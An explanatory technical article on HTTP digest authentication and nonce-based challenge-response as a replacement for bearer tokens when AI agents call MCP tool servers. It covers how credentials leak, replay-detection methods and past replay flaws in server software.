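# Nonce-based challenge-response for authenticating AI agents to tool servers: what HTTP digest authentication offers and lacks

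## Why agents send reusable secrets to tool servers, and what a challenge replaces

Nonce-based challenge-response is a way for a program to prove to a server that it holds a secret without ever sending the secret. HTTP digest authentication, which the internet standard RFC 7616 now defines, is the web's oldest standard example. AI agents mostly do something simpler. An agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until a task is done, and when it calls a tool over the internet it usually just puts the secret into the request. The lines below come from a sample request that Arcade, a company that makes tool-calling software for agents, published for developers:

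```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: cabins.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: book_cabin
```

This request asks the server at cabins.example.com to run a tool called book_cabin. The third line contains the secret. Anyone who reads that line can copy the secret into their own request, and the server will book cabins for them until the secret expires or someone cancels it.

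The language model never contacts the cabin server itself. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes the loop. The agent gives the model context, the model picks a tool in its output, the agent calls the tool, and the result goes back to the model as further context. So the agent program writes the HTTP request and adds the secret, which the model doesn't need to see. The cabin server is a tool server, a service that agents call over HTTP to read data or take an action. Many agents discover and call tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

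The secret is usually an API key or an access token. An API key is a string that a service gives a customer, and it tends to stay valid until someone revokes it. An access token is a string that an authorization server issues after a user or administrator approves the access, normally for a limited time and a limited set of actions. OAuth is the standard framework for issuing access tokens. API keys and access tokens are both bearer credentials, meaning that they work for whoever presents them. The token above contains a signature, and its visible characters decode to the name of the signing algorithm, but the signature proves only that the authorization server made the token, not who is sending it.

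### What MCP requires

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026, which the login-software company WorkOS (2026) described as current in September, makes authorization optional. A server that uses it over HTTP should follow Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, which describes an OAuth flow. The client, the part of the agent that communicates over MCP, sends a request with no token. The server refuses it with status code 401 and a header that points to its authorization server. The client opens a browser, the user approves, and the authorization server issues an access token. The client must then send that token in the Authorization header of every HTTP request.

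Under the transport rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client sends each request as its own HTTP POST. The July revision removed protocol-level sessions, so later calls cannot rely on a login at the start of a conversation. An agent that makes two hundred tool calls within a token's lifetime sends it two hundred times.

The rules do limit where a stolen token can be used. When the client asks for a token, it must name the server it intends to call, and that server must reject any token not meant for it. The server also may not pass the token along to another service. If it needs to call one, it gets a separate token of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* also recommends that authorization servers issue short-lived tokens. A token that leaks from the cabin server should therefore work only there and only for a short time, but anyone who has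 it can use it until it expires.

MCP already requires better protection, known as PKCE, while the client is obtaining its token. The client generates a random string and starts the login by sending the authorization server only the string's hash. (A hash is a fixed-length value computed from some data; nobody can feasibly work backwards from it, though anyone can guess the data and check the guess.) The server then sends the client a temporary code, which the client exchanges for the token by presenting the code with the original string. A thief who intercepts only the code can't make the exchange. PKCE doesn't protect the token after the server issues it, and the token is a plain bearer credential.

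A local tool server runs on the user's own machine as a subprocess that the agent starts and communicates with over standard input and output. It takes its credentials from the environment rather than from HTTP headers, but it usually still sends the secret over the network when it calls a remote service. A local server for Google Maps, for example, sends the user's API key to Google.

### How tool servers authenticate in practice

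Much of the dependence on keys comes from the APIs that tool servers wrap. In a survey by Zuplo (2026), a company that sells API gateways, 58% of people building MCP servers were wrapping an existing API, and a wrapper needs whatever credential that API accepts. Some of these services don't support OAuth, as the security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), so many MCP tools ask the user for a long-term API key. Early example code added to the dependence. Skverer (2025) recalls in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* that almost all the first sample servers used credentials that never expire, such as GitHub personal access tokens, which users create by hand, and that thousands of developers then built on the pattern. MCP itself had no authentication rules until March 2025.

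Developers' guides pair two figures from separate studies that measured different things: about a quarter of public MCP servers have no authentication, and 53% rely on static keys. Some guides wrongly attribute both figures to one 2026 audit.

The claim that a quarter of MCP servers have no authentication most likely comes from a Zuplo survey, which ran from mid-November to mid-December 2025 among technical professionals from the company's own network and the wider MCP community. In it, 24% of respondents ran servers with no authentication. Zuplo's announcement rounds this to a quarter of MCP servers, but the figure is a share of the people who chose to answer a vendor's survey, not of public servers, and the announcement doesn't give the number of respondents.

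The 53% figure comes from an October 2025 study of documentation by Skverer and colleagues at the security company Astrix. They downloaded the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, favouring those with many stars, and used a language model to classify the credentials each file mentioned. About 53% of servers used static API keys or access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and 26.4% were classified as "unknown", which Skverer attributes partly to the language model's difficulty in telling the types apart. Around 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the study covers closer to 3,700 servers than the 5,200 in its headline. Many of these are programs that people run on their own machines, so it is inaccurate to call the servers "public".

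A newer count looked at live servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, queried FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and got 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the opening message of the MCP protocol and kept the 7,973 that answered properly. Two researchers checked a random hundred of these by hand and found one false positive. Of the 7,973:

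- 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication,
- 2,312 (29.00%) took a static token or API key,
- 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

This is the best of the three figures here, though it misses local servers and anything inside a company network. The 40% also needs careful reading, because most of the unauthenticated servers that the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations. One exception let any caller query more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. "No authentication" can mean that a server lists its tools to anonymous callers, or that it also lets them use those tools to get data. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a study of servers that organisations had left reachable from the internet, found that about 70% showed their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, but only about 42% returned real data when the caller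 used one.

A better kind of credential doesn't help a server that requires none until its operator starts requiring one. Zhou and colleagues counted 4,740 servers that do require authentication, of which 49% use static secrets and 51% use OAuth, with no other category. OAuth in the form MCP prescribes gives the client a bearer token, so the credentials these servers require are very likely ones a thief could reuse.

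### The Drift tokens

The sales-software firm Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. In 2025 someone stole the OAuth tokens that Drift held for connecting to its customers' other systems, such as the customer database service Salesforce.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of the incident-response firm Mandiant on how the tokens were stolen. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded several code repositories and explored the company's systems. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

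Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the case, that from 8 August until at least 18 August the intruder presented the tokens to Salesforce and exported large volumes of data from numerous companies' accounts. The intruder then searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email integration to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. None of this required a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token of the Drift application. Larsen puts the number of known victims at 700 or more in *Salesloft*, a September news report in The Record.

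Drift's tokens worked from any network address, so little distinguished a thief from the owner. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known list of addresses, and Salesloft advised its partners to treat any successful login with a Drift token from elsewhere as suspect. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves with each provider.

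A challenge-response scheme might not have prevented this. The intruder took the tokens from the storage of the service that used them, not off the network, and could have copied a password for answering challenges just as easily if Drift had kept it in the same place. A secret that cannot leave the machine would have helped. For this reason, Kasselman and colleagues suggest hardware-backed key storage for agents, but do not require it.

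### Where a secret can be copied

A bearer credential is exposed on the network, in a log or gateway along the way, at the tool server, and in the agent's own storage. A scheme can protect credentials well in one of these places and badly in another, so it helps to consider each separately.

HTTPS provides most of the protection for a secret on the network by encrypting the request that carries it. However, TrendAI's *MCP Security* counted 492 MCP servers with neither client authentication nor encrypted traffic. Those servers required no credentials, so there were none to steal from their traffic, and the count shows only that some people run tool servers over unencrypted connections.

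HTTPS protects a request only until the next machine decrypts it, and that machine is often not the tool server. Many companies route agents through a gateway, an intermediary that receives an agent's requests and forwards them. Kasselman and colleagues note that gateways and proxies often end the encrypted connection and open a new one. In between, the Authorization header is plain text. MCP also puts the method and tool names in the headers so that intermediaries can route a request without reading its body. If the gateway logs whole headers, everyone with access to the log can read the secret. Tools can also expose secrets held in logs. Wiz describes a tool on an exposed server that fetched a cloud function's logs, which contained API keys.

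A tool server has to receive a bearer credential to check it, so it can also keep the credential, by design or by accident. The MCP security rules mention that thieves can obtain tokens a server has cached or logged. What a thief gets from a break-in depends on what the server stores. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) reports a November theft of both password hashes and live tokens for all users of Chainalysis, a blockchain-analysis company. Chainalysis is not an MCP tool server, but the theft illustrates how the two kinds of data differ, since a thief can use a live token immediately but still has to guess the password behind an ordinary hash.

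Secrets are also stored at the agent's end, as Drift's tokens were. Trail of Bits found that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab take credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often through a configuration file that the agent application manages. Skverer found that, across GitHub, 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables. With hosted agents, the secrets are on someone else's machine. Customers who connect Microsoft Security Copilot to outside security products give Microsoft passwords, API keys or OAuth client secrets, which it stores on its servers, according to Okta's *Threat Research*. In October 2026, the team behind the coding agent OpenCode warned that a breach of its web console may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI,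 Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

### What a challenge changes

HTTP calls the 401 response that starts the MCP login a challenge. MCP's challenge specifies where the client can get a token and what permissions to ask for, but the same answer still works the next day because the challenge has no nonce. A nonce is a value that the server uses once or for a short time so that it can recognise an old answer.

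With a shared secret, such as a password, both sides hold the same value (or something derived from it), and the server checks the client's answer by repeating the computation. With a key pair, the client signs using a private key that it never shares, and the server verifies the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign.

In a challenge-response scheme, the server sends a nonce, and the client replies with a value computed from the nonce that only a holder of the secret could produce. The client does not send the secret itself. Someone who copies the reply from the network or a log can still try a replay, which means sending the captured message to the same server again, but the server can recognise the old nonce and refuse the message.

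## How HTTP digest authentication computes and checks a response

Digest authentication began as a fix for Basic authentication, the login scheme in the original HTTP/1.0 specification. A client using Basic joins the username and password with a colon, encodes the result in base64 and sends it with each request. Base64 rewrites data in a limited set of characters without hiding it, so anyone who copies the encoded string can recover the password. For example, the username "Aladdin" with the password "open sesame" becomes `QWxhZGRpbjpvcGVuIHNlc2FtZQ==`.

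*An Extension to HTTP* (Franks, Hallam-Baker and colleagues, 1997), published as RFC 2069, proposed sending a hash instead of the password. It aimed for "a weak access authentication method" without Basic's worst flaws, and it ranked digest below the Kerberos login system and any scheme that gives the client a private key. Two years later, most of the same people revised it as RFC 2617, *HTTP Authentication* (Franks, Hallam-Baker and colleagues, 1999), which added a random value that the client chooses and a running count of requests. The revision also replaced an elaborate optional checksum for message bodies with the simpler one that digest still has.

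The current standard, RFC 7616, borrows heavily from the 1999 text by Franks and colleagues. *HTTP Digest Access Authentication* (Shekh-Yusef, Ahrens and Bremer, 2015), as the RFC is titled, requires every implementation to support SHA-256 and names SHA-512/256 as a backup. It keeps the much older MD5 only for compatibility with existing clients and servers, and marks it "not recommended". It also lets clients hash the username, sets rules for non-English characters, and makes the 1999 additions compulsory. Franks and colleagues had urged every service that used Basic to switch to digest as soon as practical. The 2015 text drops that sentence and adds a recommendation to run digest over HTTPS.

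### The challenge

The worked example in RFC 7616 has a user called Mufasa, whose password is "Circle of Life". The client and the server both know the password beforehand, and the standard doesn't cover how they agreed on it. The client asks www.example.org for the page `/dir/index.html` without any credentials. The server refuses with status code 401 and a WWW-Authenticate header, which names the Digest scheme and gives five values:

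- `realm` names the set of accounts that the server will check, here `http-auth@example.org`. A browser displays it so that the user knows which password to type.
- `qop`, short for "quality of protection", lists what the response can cover. The server in the example offers both options: with `auth` the response covers the request's method and address, and with `auth-int` it also covers the body.
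- `algorithm` names the hash function, here SHA-256. If the server leaves it out, the client must assume MD5.
- `nonce` is the fresh value, here `7ypf/xlj9XXwfDPEoM4URrv/xwf94BcCAzFZH4GiTo0v`. The server decides how to build it, and the client treats it as an arbitrary string.
- `opaque` is another string, which the client returns unchanged. A server can use it to carry information about the login from one request to the next.

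The server in the example also sends a copy of this challenge with MD5 as the algorithm, for clients that don't support SHA-256. A server has to list its preferred algorithm first, and the client should use the first one it supports.

### The client's answer

The client now repeats its request with an Authorization header. It copies the realm, algorithm, nonce and opaque values from the challenge and adds these:

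```
username="Mufasa"
uri="/dir/index.html"
qop=auth
nc=00000001
cnonce="f2/wE4q74E6zIJEtWaHKaf5wv/H5QzzpXusqGemxURZJ"
response="753927fa0e85d155564e2e272a28d1802ca10daf4496794697cf8db5856cb6c1"
```

The `uri` field repeats the address from the top of the request, because a proxy on the way may rewrite that line. The server must confirm that both point to the same page. `nc` is the nonce count, eight hexadecimal digits that give the number of requests the client has made with this nonce, including the current one. `cnonce` is the client's own random value. The `response` is the proof that the client knows the password, and it comes from three hashes. If H stands for the hash function, here SHA-256, the formulas with `qop=auth` are:

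```
A1       = username ":" realm ":" password
A2       = method ":" uri
response = H( H(A1) ":" nonce ":" nc ":" cnonce ":" qop ":" H(A2) )
```

With `auth-int`, A2 gets one more part, a colon followed by the hash of the request body.

For Mufasa's request, the client first hashes these two strings separately:

```
A1 = Mufasa:http-auth@example.org:Circle of Life
A2 = GET:/dir/index.html
```

It writes each result as 64 hexadecimal characters and puts them at the two ends of a longer string. In the line below, H(A1) and H(A2) stand for those characters:

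```
H(A1):7ypf/xlj9XXwfDPEoM4URrv/xwf94BcCAzFZH4GiTo0v:00000001:f2/wE4q74E6zIJEtWaHKaf5wv/H5QzzpXusqGemxURZJ:auth:H(A2)
```

The SHA-256 hash of that string is the response in the header, which starts with `753927fa`. A client that picked the MD5 challenge would follow the same steps and get `8ca523f5e9506fed4657c9700eebdbec`, which is half as long. The client and server must hash exactly the same strings. An extra space beside a colon, or a capital O in "of", would produce an unrelated hash and the login would fail.

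Each input is there for a reason:

| Input | Who chooses it | Why the hash includes it |
|---|---|---|
| username and password | both sides, beforehand | only someone who knows the password, or H(A1), can compute the response |
| realm | server | the same password gives a different H(A1) on another site |
| nonce | server | an answer to one challenge doesn't fit another |
| nc | client | the server can notice a repeated request |
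| cnonce | client | a hostile server can't work out the answers in advance |
| qop | client, from the server's list | changing the option on the way spoils the response |
| method and uri | client | an answer for one page doesn't open another |

The cnonce guards against an attack that the 1997 formula allowed. That formula hashed only H(A1), the nonce and H(A2), so whoever chose the nonce controlled everything in the hash except the secret. A hostile server could choose one nonce, compute the response for each of 100 million common passwords in advance, and send that nonce to every visitor. It could then look up each visitor's response in the table to find the password. The standard estimates that the table would take up only about 3.2 gigabytes. When the client adds a random value to the hash, the table is useless, and the attacker has to start guessing again for every response.

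### The server's check

The server uses the username to look up the password or a stored H(A1). It then repeats the client's calculation with the nonce, nc, cnonce and qop from the header, and compares the result with the response it received. H(A1) is enough for this check because the formula uses the password only to compute H(A1). For the same reason, anyone who steals H(A1) from the server can log in without knowing the password.

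If the response is wrong, the server refuses the request and should log the failure, since repeated failures may mean that someone is guessing passwords. If the only problem is that the nonce is too old, the server sends a new one with the flag `stale=true`, and the client recalculates the response without asking the user for the password again.

The client can reuse the nonce for later requests by raising nc by one, picking a cnonce and sending the header without waiting for a new challenge. An agent that makes two hundred calls to one server would get one refusal at the start and then send two hundred different responses, as long as the server kept accepting the nonce.

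A successful reply can include an Authentication-Info header. One possible field, `nextnonce`, gives the client a nonce to use next time. Another, `rspauth`, is the server's own proof that it knows the secret. The server calculates it with the same formula and the same nonce, nc and cnonce, but leaves the method out of A2. For Mufasa's request, A2 would be:

```
:/dir/index.html
```

If the server included the method when computing `rspauth`, the result would be identical to the response the client had just sent, and an impostor could pass the check by copying it back. Without the method, the server has to know H(A1) to produce the right value.

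This proof is optional, and the client can check `rspauth` only after sending its request, so an impostor would already have received any private data in the request. Shekh-Yusef and colleagues list the client's inability to authenticate the server among digest's weaknesses, even though the same standard includes `rspauth`. On the web, HTTPS certificates authenticate the server before the client sends its request.

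### Session keys

Each hash algorithm also has a variant with "-sess" at the end of its name, such as SHA-256-sess. It changes only A1:

```
A1 = H( username ":" realm ":" password ) ":" nonce ":" cnonce
```

The nonce here comes from the server's challenge, and the cnonce comes from the client's first answer to it. H(A1) therefore changes with every login session and works as a temporary key, while in the ordinary version it stays the same until the password changes.

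The idea was to let a separate authentication service hold the permanent secret. The service could compute each session's key and pass it to the web server, which could then check that session's requests without ever holding the password or its permanent hash. This would help companies that run many tool servers, because a break-in at one would expose only temporary keys. But the standard doesn't define how the service and the web server would communicate, so anyone who wanted this would have to build that part.

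Few programs seem to have used the variant. When Firefox's developers were deciding whether to include SHA-256-sess, one contributor noted that the Apache web server didn't support even the older MD5-sess, and another knew of no popular server that supported SHA-256-sess. The developers added it anyway because it took little extra code.

### What a copied response is worth

Suppose a gateway between an agent and a tool server logs every Authorization header, and someone reads the log. Basic authentication gives the reader the password. They can log in as the user until someone changes it, and they can try it on other sites, since people often reuse passwords. A bearer token doesn't reveal a password, but the reader can use it to make any request it allows until it expires.

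An eavesdropper learns much less from a digest header than from a Basic one. The digest header contains the username, the realm, the address of one request, the nonce, nc, cnonce and the response. To request a different page or answer a new nonce, the eavesdropper would need H(A1), which they can't calculate backwards from the response. Franks and colleagues described the difference in 1999 with a database for paying subscribers. Someone who overheard a Basic login could read the whole database, but someone who overheard a digest login would get only that one exchange.

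The log reader can still send the same request again, which may work if the server doesn't check for repeats. With `qop=auth`, they can also change the body, because the response doesn't cover it. They can also guess the password, and would soon find one like "Circle of Life". For each guess, they compute the response from the values in the header and compare it with the one in the log, without contacting the server.

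SHA-256 is a better hash function than MD5, but it doesn't help much against password guessing. Like MD5, it is built to be fast, and guessing a weak password is far easier than breaking any widely used hash function. Shekh-Yusef and colleagues write that a choice of algorithms makes digest no safer with passwords that people can remember. They recommend secrets with at least 128 bits of randomness, which are infeasible to guess. People can't memorise such secrets, but an agent could easily store one.

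Digest also doesn't encrypt anything, so without HTTPS an eavesdropper can read the request and the page the server returns. The username is sent in plain text too, unless the server asks for the hashed form introduced in the 2015 standard. In that case, the client sends a hash of the username and realm instead. The hash hides the name only from someone who can't guess it, and the server needs a list of hashed names to look users up.

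### Support today

Browsers have supported digest with MD5 for many years, but SHA-256 was slow to arrive. The request for it at Mozilla, ph's *SHA 256 Digest Authentication*, dates from the time of Firefox 3.0. A developer closed it, saying that Mozilla would want an internet standard first, and someone else reopened it because RFC 7616 already was one. The developer admitted that he had missed the RFC, but he doubted that enough people used digest to justify maintaining the code. Volunteers wrote the SHA-256 code, and it came out in Firefox 93 in 2021. Firefox still sends usernames unhashed. A Mozilla bug report about this, dveditz's *Firefox doesn't support userhash in Digest Auth from rfc7616*, was still open in March 2026.

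Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, took up the matter when Ryabkov (2023), in *Intent to Ship*, offered to write the code. His company makes small devices with a settings page that the owner opens in a browser. Such devices usually can't use HTTPS because they have no certificate that browsers trust, but digest at least keeps the password off the network. Ryabkov says most such devices send the password in plain text instead.

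The Chromium engineers were unenthusiastic. David Benjamin wrote that "HTTP digest auth is a dead end and should not be used", and that logging in without HTTPS made no sense as a security goal. Jeffrey Yasskin pointed out that an attacker who can alter traffic can replace the digest challenge with a Basic one, and the browser will then send the raw password without the user seeing any difference. Nobody had figures on how many sites use digest, though Ryabkov recalled a Microsoft engineer's comment that usage was extremely low. In July 2023 the reviewers still approved SHA-256 and username hashing, as a small improvement for people who already depend on digest.

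They left out SHA-512/256, which Firefox didn't support either. A few days later Benjamin found a mistake in RFC 7616 and argued that Chromium should probably leave the algorithm out for good. The standard's worked example for SHA-512/256 actually uses a SHA-512 hash cut down to 256 bits, which gives a different result because SHA-512/256 starts from different internal values. A program that follows the standard's text and one that follows its example will therefore reject each other's responses. Someone had reported the error in 2016, but the working group closed shortly afterwards and the report was still pending in 2023. Benjamin found no such problem with SHA-256, the algorithm in Mufasa's example.

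Safari is harder to judge. Jansen (2016), in *Request for implementation of the lately required HTTP Digest Authentication algorithm additions*, asked for the new algorithms in WebKit, the project that makes Safari's browser engine. WebKit closed the request as "invalid", probably just because it went to the wrong place. In an earlier report, *Invalid Warning For HTTP Digest Authentication*, dac514 (2008) complained that Safari wrongly warned users that digest would send their password in the clear. A WebKit developer replied that the code belonged to CFNetwork, Apple's own networking software.

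The lighttpd web server has offered SHA-256 since May 2019. In 2021, a contributor working on the Firefox code glanced at the documentation for Apache and nginx, two of the most widely used web servers, and found no sign of SHA-256 in either. The WildFly application server supports both new algorithms, and *Configuring the Digest Mechanism to Make Use of Additional Algorithms* (Krepinska Vilkolakova, 2023) explains how to turn them on. GNU libmicrohttpd, a small library for building a web server into another program, added SHA-256 in version 0.9.62. In *Add support for RFC 7616 (Digest Auth with SHA-256)*, rockdaboot (2017) had requested the feature and mentioned that the download tools curl and Wget2 already had it.

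An agent can use digest authentication without a browser, through any HTTP software that computes digest responses, such as curl, which is already on many of the machines where agents run. But a client sends a digest response only if the server requests one, and tool servers that follow MCP's authorization rules request an OAuth token instead.

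## Detecting a replayed request

A copied digest request passes the server's calculation because it contains the same nonce, nc, cnonce and response as the original. A nonce therefore stops replay only if the server also checks whether it issued the nonce, how old the nonce is, and whether an earlier request has already used it. RFC 7616 leaves most of this to server developers. It requires clients to send the nonce count but only explains how a server can use it, and it lets a server accept a nonce that is no longer fresh. Some digest servers might therefore accept a captured request for years, while others would always reject it.

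### Timestamps and a server secret

The standard's example of a nonce is the base64 encoding of this string:

```
timestamp H(timestamp ":" ETag ":" secret-data)
```

The timestamp is the time when the server made the nonce. The ETag is a web server's label for the current version of a page. Only the server knows the secret data. When a client returns the nonce, the server reads the timestamp, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the nonce. It refuses the nonce if the hashes differ or the timestamp is too old. Without the secret data, nobody can make up a nonce that passes or put a later time on an old one.

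This check needs little storage because the server keeps its secret but no record of individual nonces. A replay can still work, but only for a limited time. The default limit in Apache's web server is five minutes. Apache's *Class DigestAuthenticator* gives the same default for Tomcat, Apache's server for Java applications.

When a nonce expires, the server refuses the request with `stale=true`, which adds one round trip. Without this flag, the client has to conclude that the username or password is wrong and get new ones. That is a bigger problem for an agent than for a person at a browser, because an agent running overnight may have nobody to ask.

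Including a page's ETag in the nonce makes a captured request useless once the page changes. But each nonce then works for only one version of one page, so a client needs a new nonce for every page and can't use one nonce for several requests at once. Shekh-Yusef and colleagues suggest that this may suit requests that change something but be too slow for other requests. It is of little use to a tool server, since an address that runs tools usually has no version for an ETag to identify.

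A server could also include the client's network address in the hash, so that a copy sent from another address fails. The RFC contradicts itself on this. Its passage on building nonces advises against the idea, because one user's requests often go through different proxies and an attacker can fake an address, but its passage on replay treats the idea as already recommended. An address check would have suited Drift, whose genuine traffic came from a known list of addresses, but it would keep rejecting genuine requests from a hosted agent that sends them from a changing pool of cloud machines.

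### Nonce counts

The server records each nonce count (nc) it has seen for every nonce in use. If the same count arrives twice for the same nonce, the later request is a replay. Someone who copied the request can't reuse it with a higher count, because the hash covers nc and computing a new hash requires H(A1).

Counting adds no round trips, and the client can send several requests at once under the same nonce. The simplest method is for the server to record the highest count so far and require every new request to exceed it. However, parallel requests can arrive out of order. If request 7 arrives before request 6, the server will refuse request 6 even though it is genuine. Tomcat instead tracks individual counts within a window, 100 counts wide by default, and keeps these records for up to 1,000 nonces. An agent program that makes calls from several processes has to share one counter between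 them or get a separate nonce for each process.

### One-time nonces

A server can also accept each nonce only once. It has to record every used nonce until the timestamp in it expires, after which the age check is enough to reject a replay. Shekh-Yusef and colleagues write that this protects "against even an immediate replay attack", though it demands a lot of the server.

Single-use nonces mainly slow down parallel requests. The server can put a `nextnonce` in each reply, so an agent that makes one call at a time always has a nonce ready. But an agent that sends ten calls together has only one nonce for all ten. The server accepts the call that arrives first and refuses the other nine as stale, and the agent has to send those again. The standard discusses this problem for pipelining, where a client sends further requests on a connection before the first reply has come back, but the problem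 also affects calls on separate connections.

The RFC offers two ways around it. A server can use one-time nonces for POST and PUT requests and timestamps for GET requests, or it can accept an old nonce for a little longer and rely on nc, which according to the RFC keeps most of the security of a new nonce.

### One captured request on three servers

Suppose the cabin-booking server at cabins.example.com used digest instead of bearer tokens. At 12:00 it gives an agent a nonce valid for five minutes. At 12:01 the agent sends its third request, with `nc=00000003`, and books a cabin. A gateway logs the complete request, and at 12:02 someone with access to the log sends an exact copy.

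If the server's only check for replay is the nonce's age, it accepts the genuine two-minute-old nonce and correct response, and books another cabin. The copy keeps working until 12:05. GoAhead, a small web server for embedded devices, had this weakness (CVE-2020-15688). According to Packet Storm, versions 3 to 5 checked the nonce only against a fixed five-minute lifetime.

If the server tracks nc, it has already recorded count 3 for this nonce, so it refuses the copy. It refuses whichever request arrives second, no matter who sent it. Someone who held back the agent's request and delivered the copy first would get the cabin, and the server would refuse the agent. The protection also depends on the server keeping its record. If the server restarts at 12:01:30 with the same secret and an empty record, it will accept the copy at 12:02 unless it refuses every nonce it has no record of.

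If the server accepts each nonce only once, the booking has its own nonce and a count of 1. The server retires that nonce at 12:01 and sends the agent a new one with the reply. At 12:02 it refuses the copy and sends a fresh challenge, which no one can answer without the password or H(A1). Tracking nc and using one-time nonces stop this attack equally well, but they differ in how many calls the agent can have under way at once.

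### Why a replayed GET seems harmless

Shekh-Yusef and colleagues consider it usually pointless to replay a simple GET. The digest response covers the page's address, so a copied request can fetch only that page, which the eavesdropper has already seen. They ask for special care with POST and PUT requests, which usually change something. An exact copy can repeat the change, and unless the digest response also covers the body, an attacker could attach different data to a valid header.

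The argument about GET assumes an eavesdropper who can read both directions of an unencrypted connection. Someone who finds request headers in a gateway's log often hasn't seen the replies, so a replayed GET would give them a document they didn't have. The document may also have changed since the original request.

The advice to use one-time nonces for POST requests doesn't help an MCP server choose which tool calls need them. An MCP client sends every call as a POST, whether the tool checks the weather or books a cabin, so a server that followed the advice would use one-time nonces for every call.

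### Replay flaws in real servers

Tomcat's developers have repaired these checks three times. In March 2011 the Tomcat security team found that Tomcat's digest code checked neither the server's nonces nor the counts, and that the server secret was hard-coded to a known string. Apache concluded that digest in Tomcat was "only as secure as BASIC authentication". That slightly overstates the weakness, because a copied header still didn't reveal the password, but anyone with a copy could replay it. Version 7.0.12 fixed the problem, CVE-2011-1184, in April 2011.

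In July 2012 Tilmann Kuhn reported a fault in the new checks: Tomcat tracked client nonces and their counts instead of server nonces. A client can pick a new cnonce for every request, so this record didn't show which counts had already been used with a server nonce. The security team found two more faults when it reviewed the code. A request with a session ID skipped authentication, which made the session ID a bearer credential. Tomcat also told clients that a nonce was stale before checking the username and password, so a client with the wrong password might simply have tried again. Version 7.0.30 fixed all three faults. Apache's advisory lists them under CVE-2012-3439, but Red Hat notes that CVE-2012-5885, CVE-2012-5886 and CVE-2012-5887 replaced that number.

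Version 7.0.30 also seems to have introduced the next flaw, which Thomas (2026) announced in August in *CVE-2026-65905*. Thomas reported that in every Tomcat release line since then, if a client used the highest count the window allowed before it had made a full window's worth of requests, someone could replay that request once. Thomas rated the severity as low, and a client that counts up one request at a time would rarely trigger the flaw. Still, it lasted about fourteen years, until versions 11.0.25, 10.1.58 and 9.0.121.

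Nicolas Daniels reported in March 2013 that the Apache web server's digest module didn't seed its nonces with proper randomness. In a cluster, where several servers share the work for one site, an attacker could replay a request from one server on another without detection if the servers used a common digest configuration. Presumably each server accepted the other's nonces as its own but had no record of the requests that had used them. Apache rated this flaw, CVE-2018-1312, as low severity and fixed it in version 2.4.33 in March 2018.

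On 1 October 2026, version 2.4.69 fixed three more flaws in the same module, all of them low in severity. They affect only servers whose operators had turned on the nonce count check or one-time nonces:

- CVE-2026-73636: an attacker positioned between client and server could make the server discard its memory entry for a client and then replay a captured one-time response.
- CVE-2026-73637: digest requests that arrived at the same time could corrupt the server's authentication records.
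- CVE-2026-48005: forged headers from someone with no password could force genuine clients to authenticate again.

Operators who left both features off avoided these flaws, but then only the nonce's age limited a replay. Apache's documentation for version 2.2, now obsolete, lists the count check as off by default, so a 2.2 server with default settings would have accepted the replayed request and booked the second cabin.

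Two other cases from 2026 are simpler because the code had no replay protection. According to GitLab's *GHSA-c7jm-38gq-h67h* (2026), http4k, a Kotlin toolkit for web services, relied on developers to supply a function that checks nonces, and its default function accepted every nonce. Since 2021, a captured response had therefore worked indefinitely on any server using the default. Versions 6.48.0, 5.42.0 and 4.51.0 fixed this in June.

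The other case is libsoup, an HTTP library from the GNOME desktop project. A February bug report, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-3099 libsoup* (2026), explains that the server code never checked whether it had issued a nonce, never expired one, and accepted any nonce count above zero. The person who reported the bug wrote that RFC 7616 requires servers to verify that the count rises. The RFC does not require this, which may be partly why developers keep leaving the check out.

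An attacker has to capture a request to exploit a replay flaw. HTTPS makes that hard on the network, so the low ratings are reasonable for an ordinary website. But an agent's requests often pass through gateways that decrypt and log them, so the ratings may understate the risk for agents.

### What agent traffic does to these checks

Agents often call several tools at once. They also pause for long stretches while the model writes or a person approves an action. The servers they call may run as many identical copies. Each of these conditions makes one of the replay checks take more work.

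The following calculation, with invented numbers, gives a sense of the memory involved. Suppose 1,000 agents each make one call per second and the server accepts a nonce for five minutes. With one-time nonces, the server has to remember

```
1,000 agents × 1 call per second × 300 seconds = 300,000 used nonces
```

At 100 bytes each, that is about 30 megabytes, which one machine can easily store. But the server must search and update the list before it runs each of the 1,000 calls per second. With nonce counts, the same agents need only about 1,000 records, one for each agent's current nonce. That would already fill Tomcat's default allowance, leaving no room for challenges that clients requested but never answered. When a server runs out of room and drops a record, it should refuse that nonce and send a new one, because treating the nonce as unused would let replays through.

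Shortening the nonce lifetime from five minutes to 30 seconds would shrink the server's list to 30,000 nonces. But if the model takes a minute to produce each call, every call arrives with an expired nonce and needs an extra round trip.

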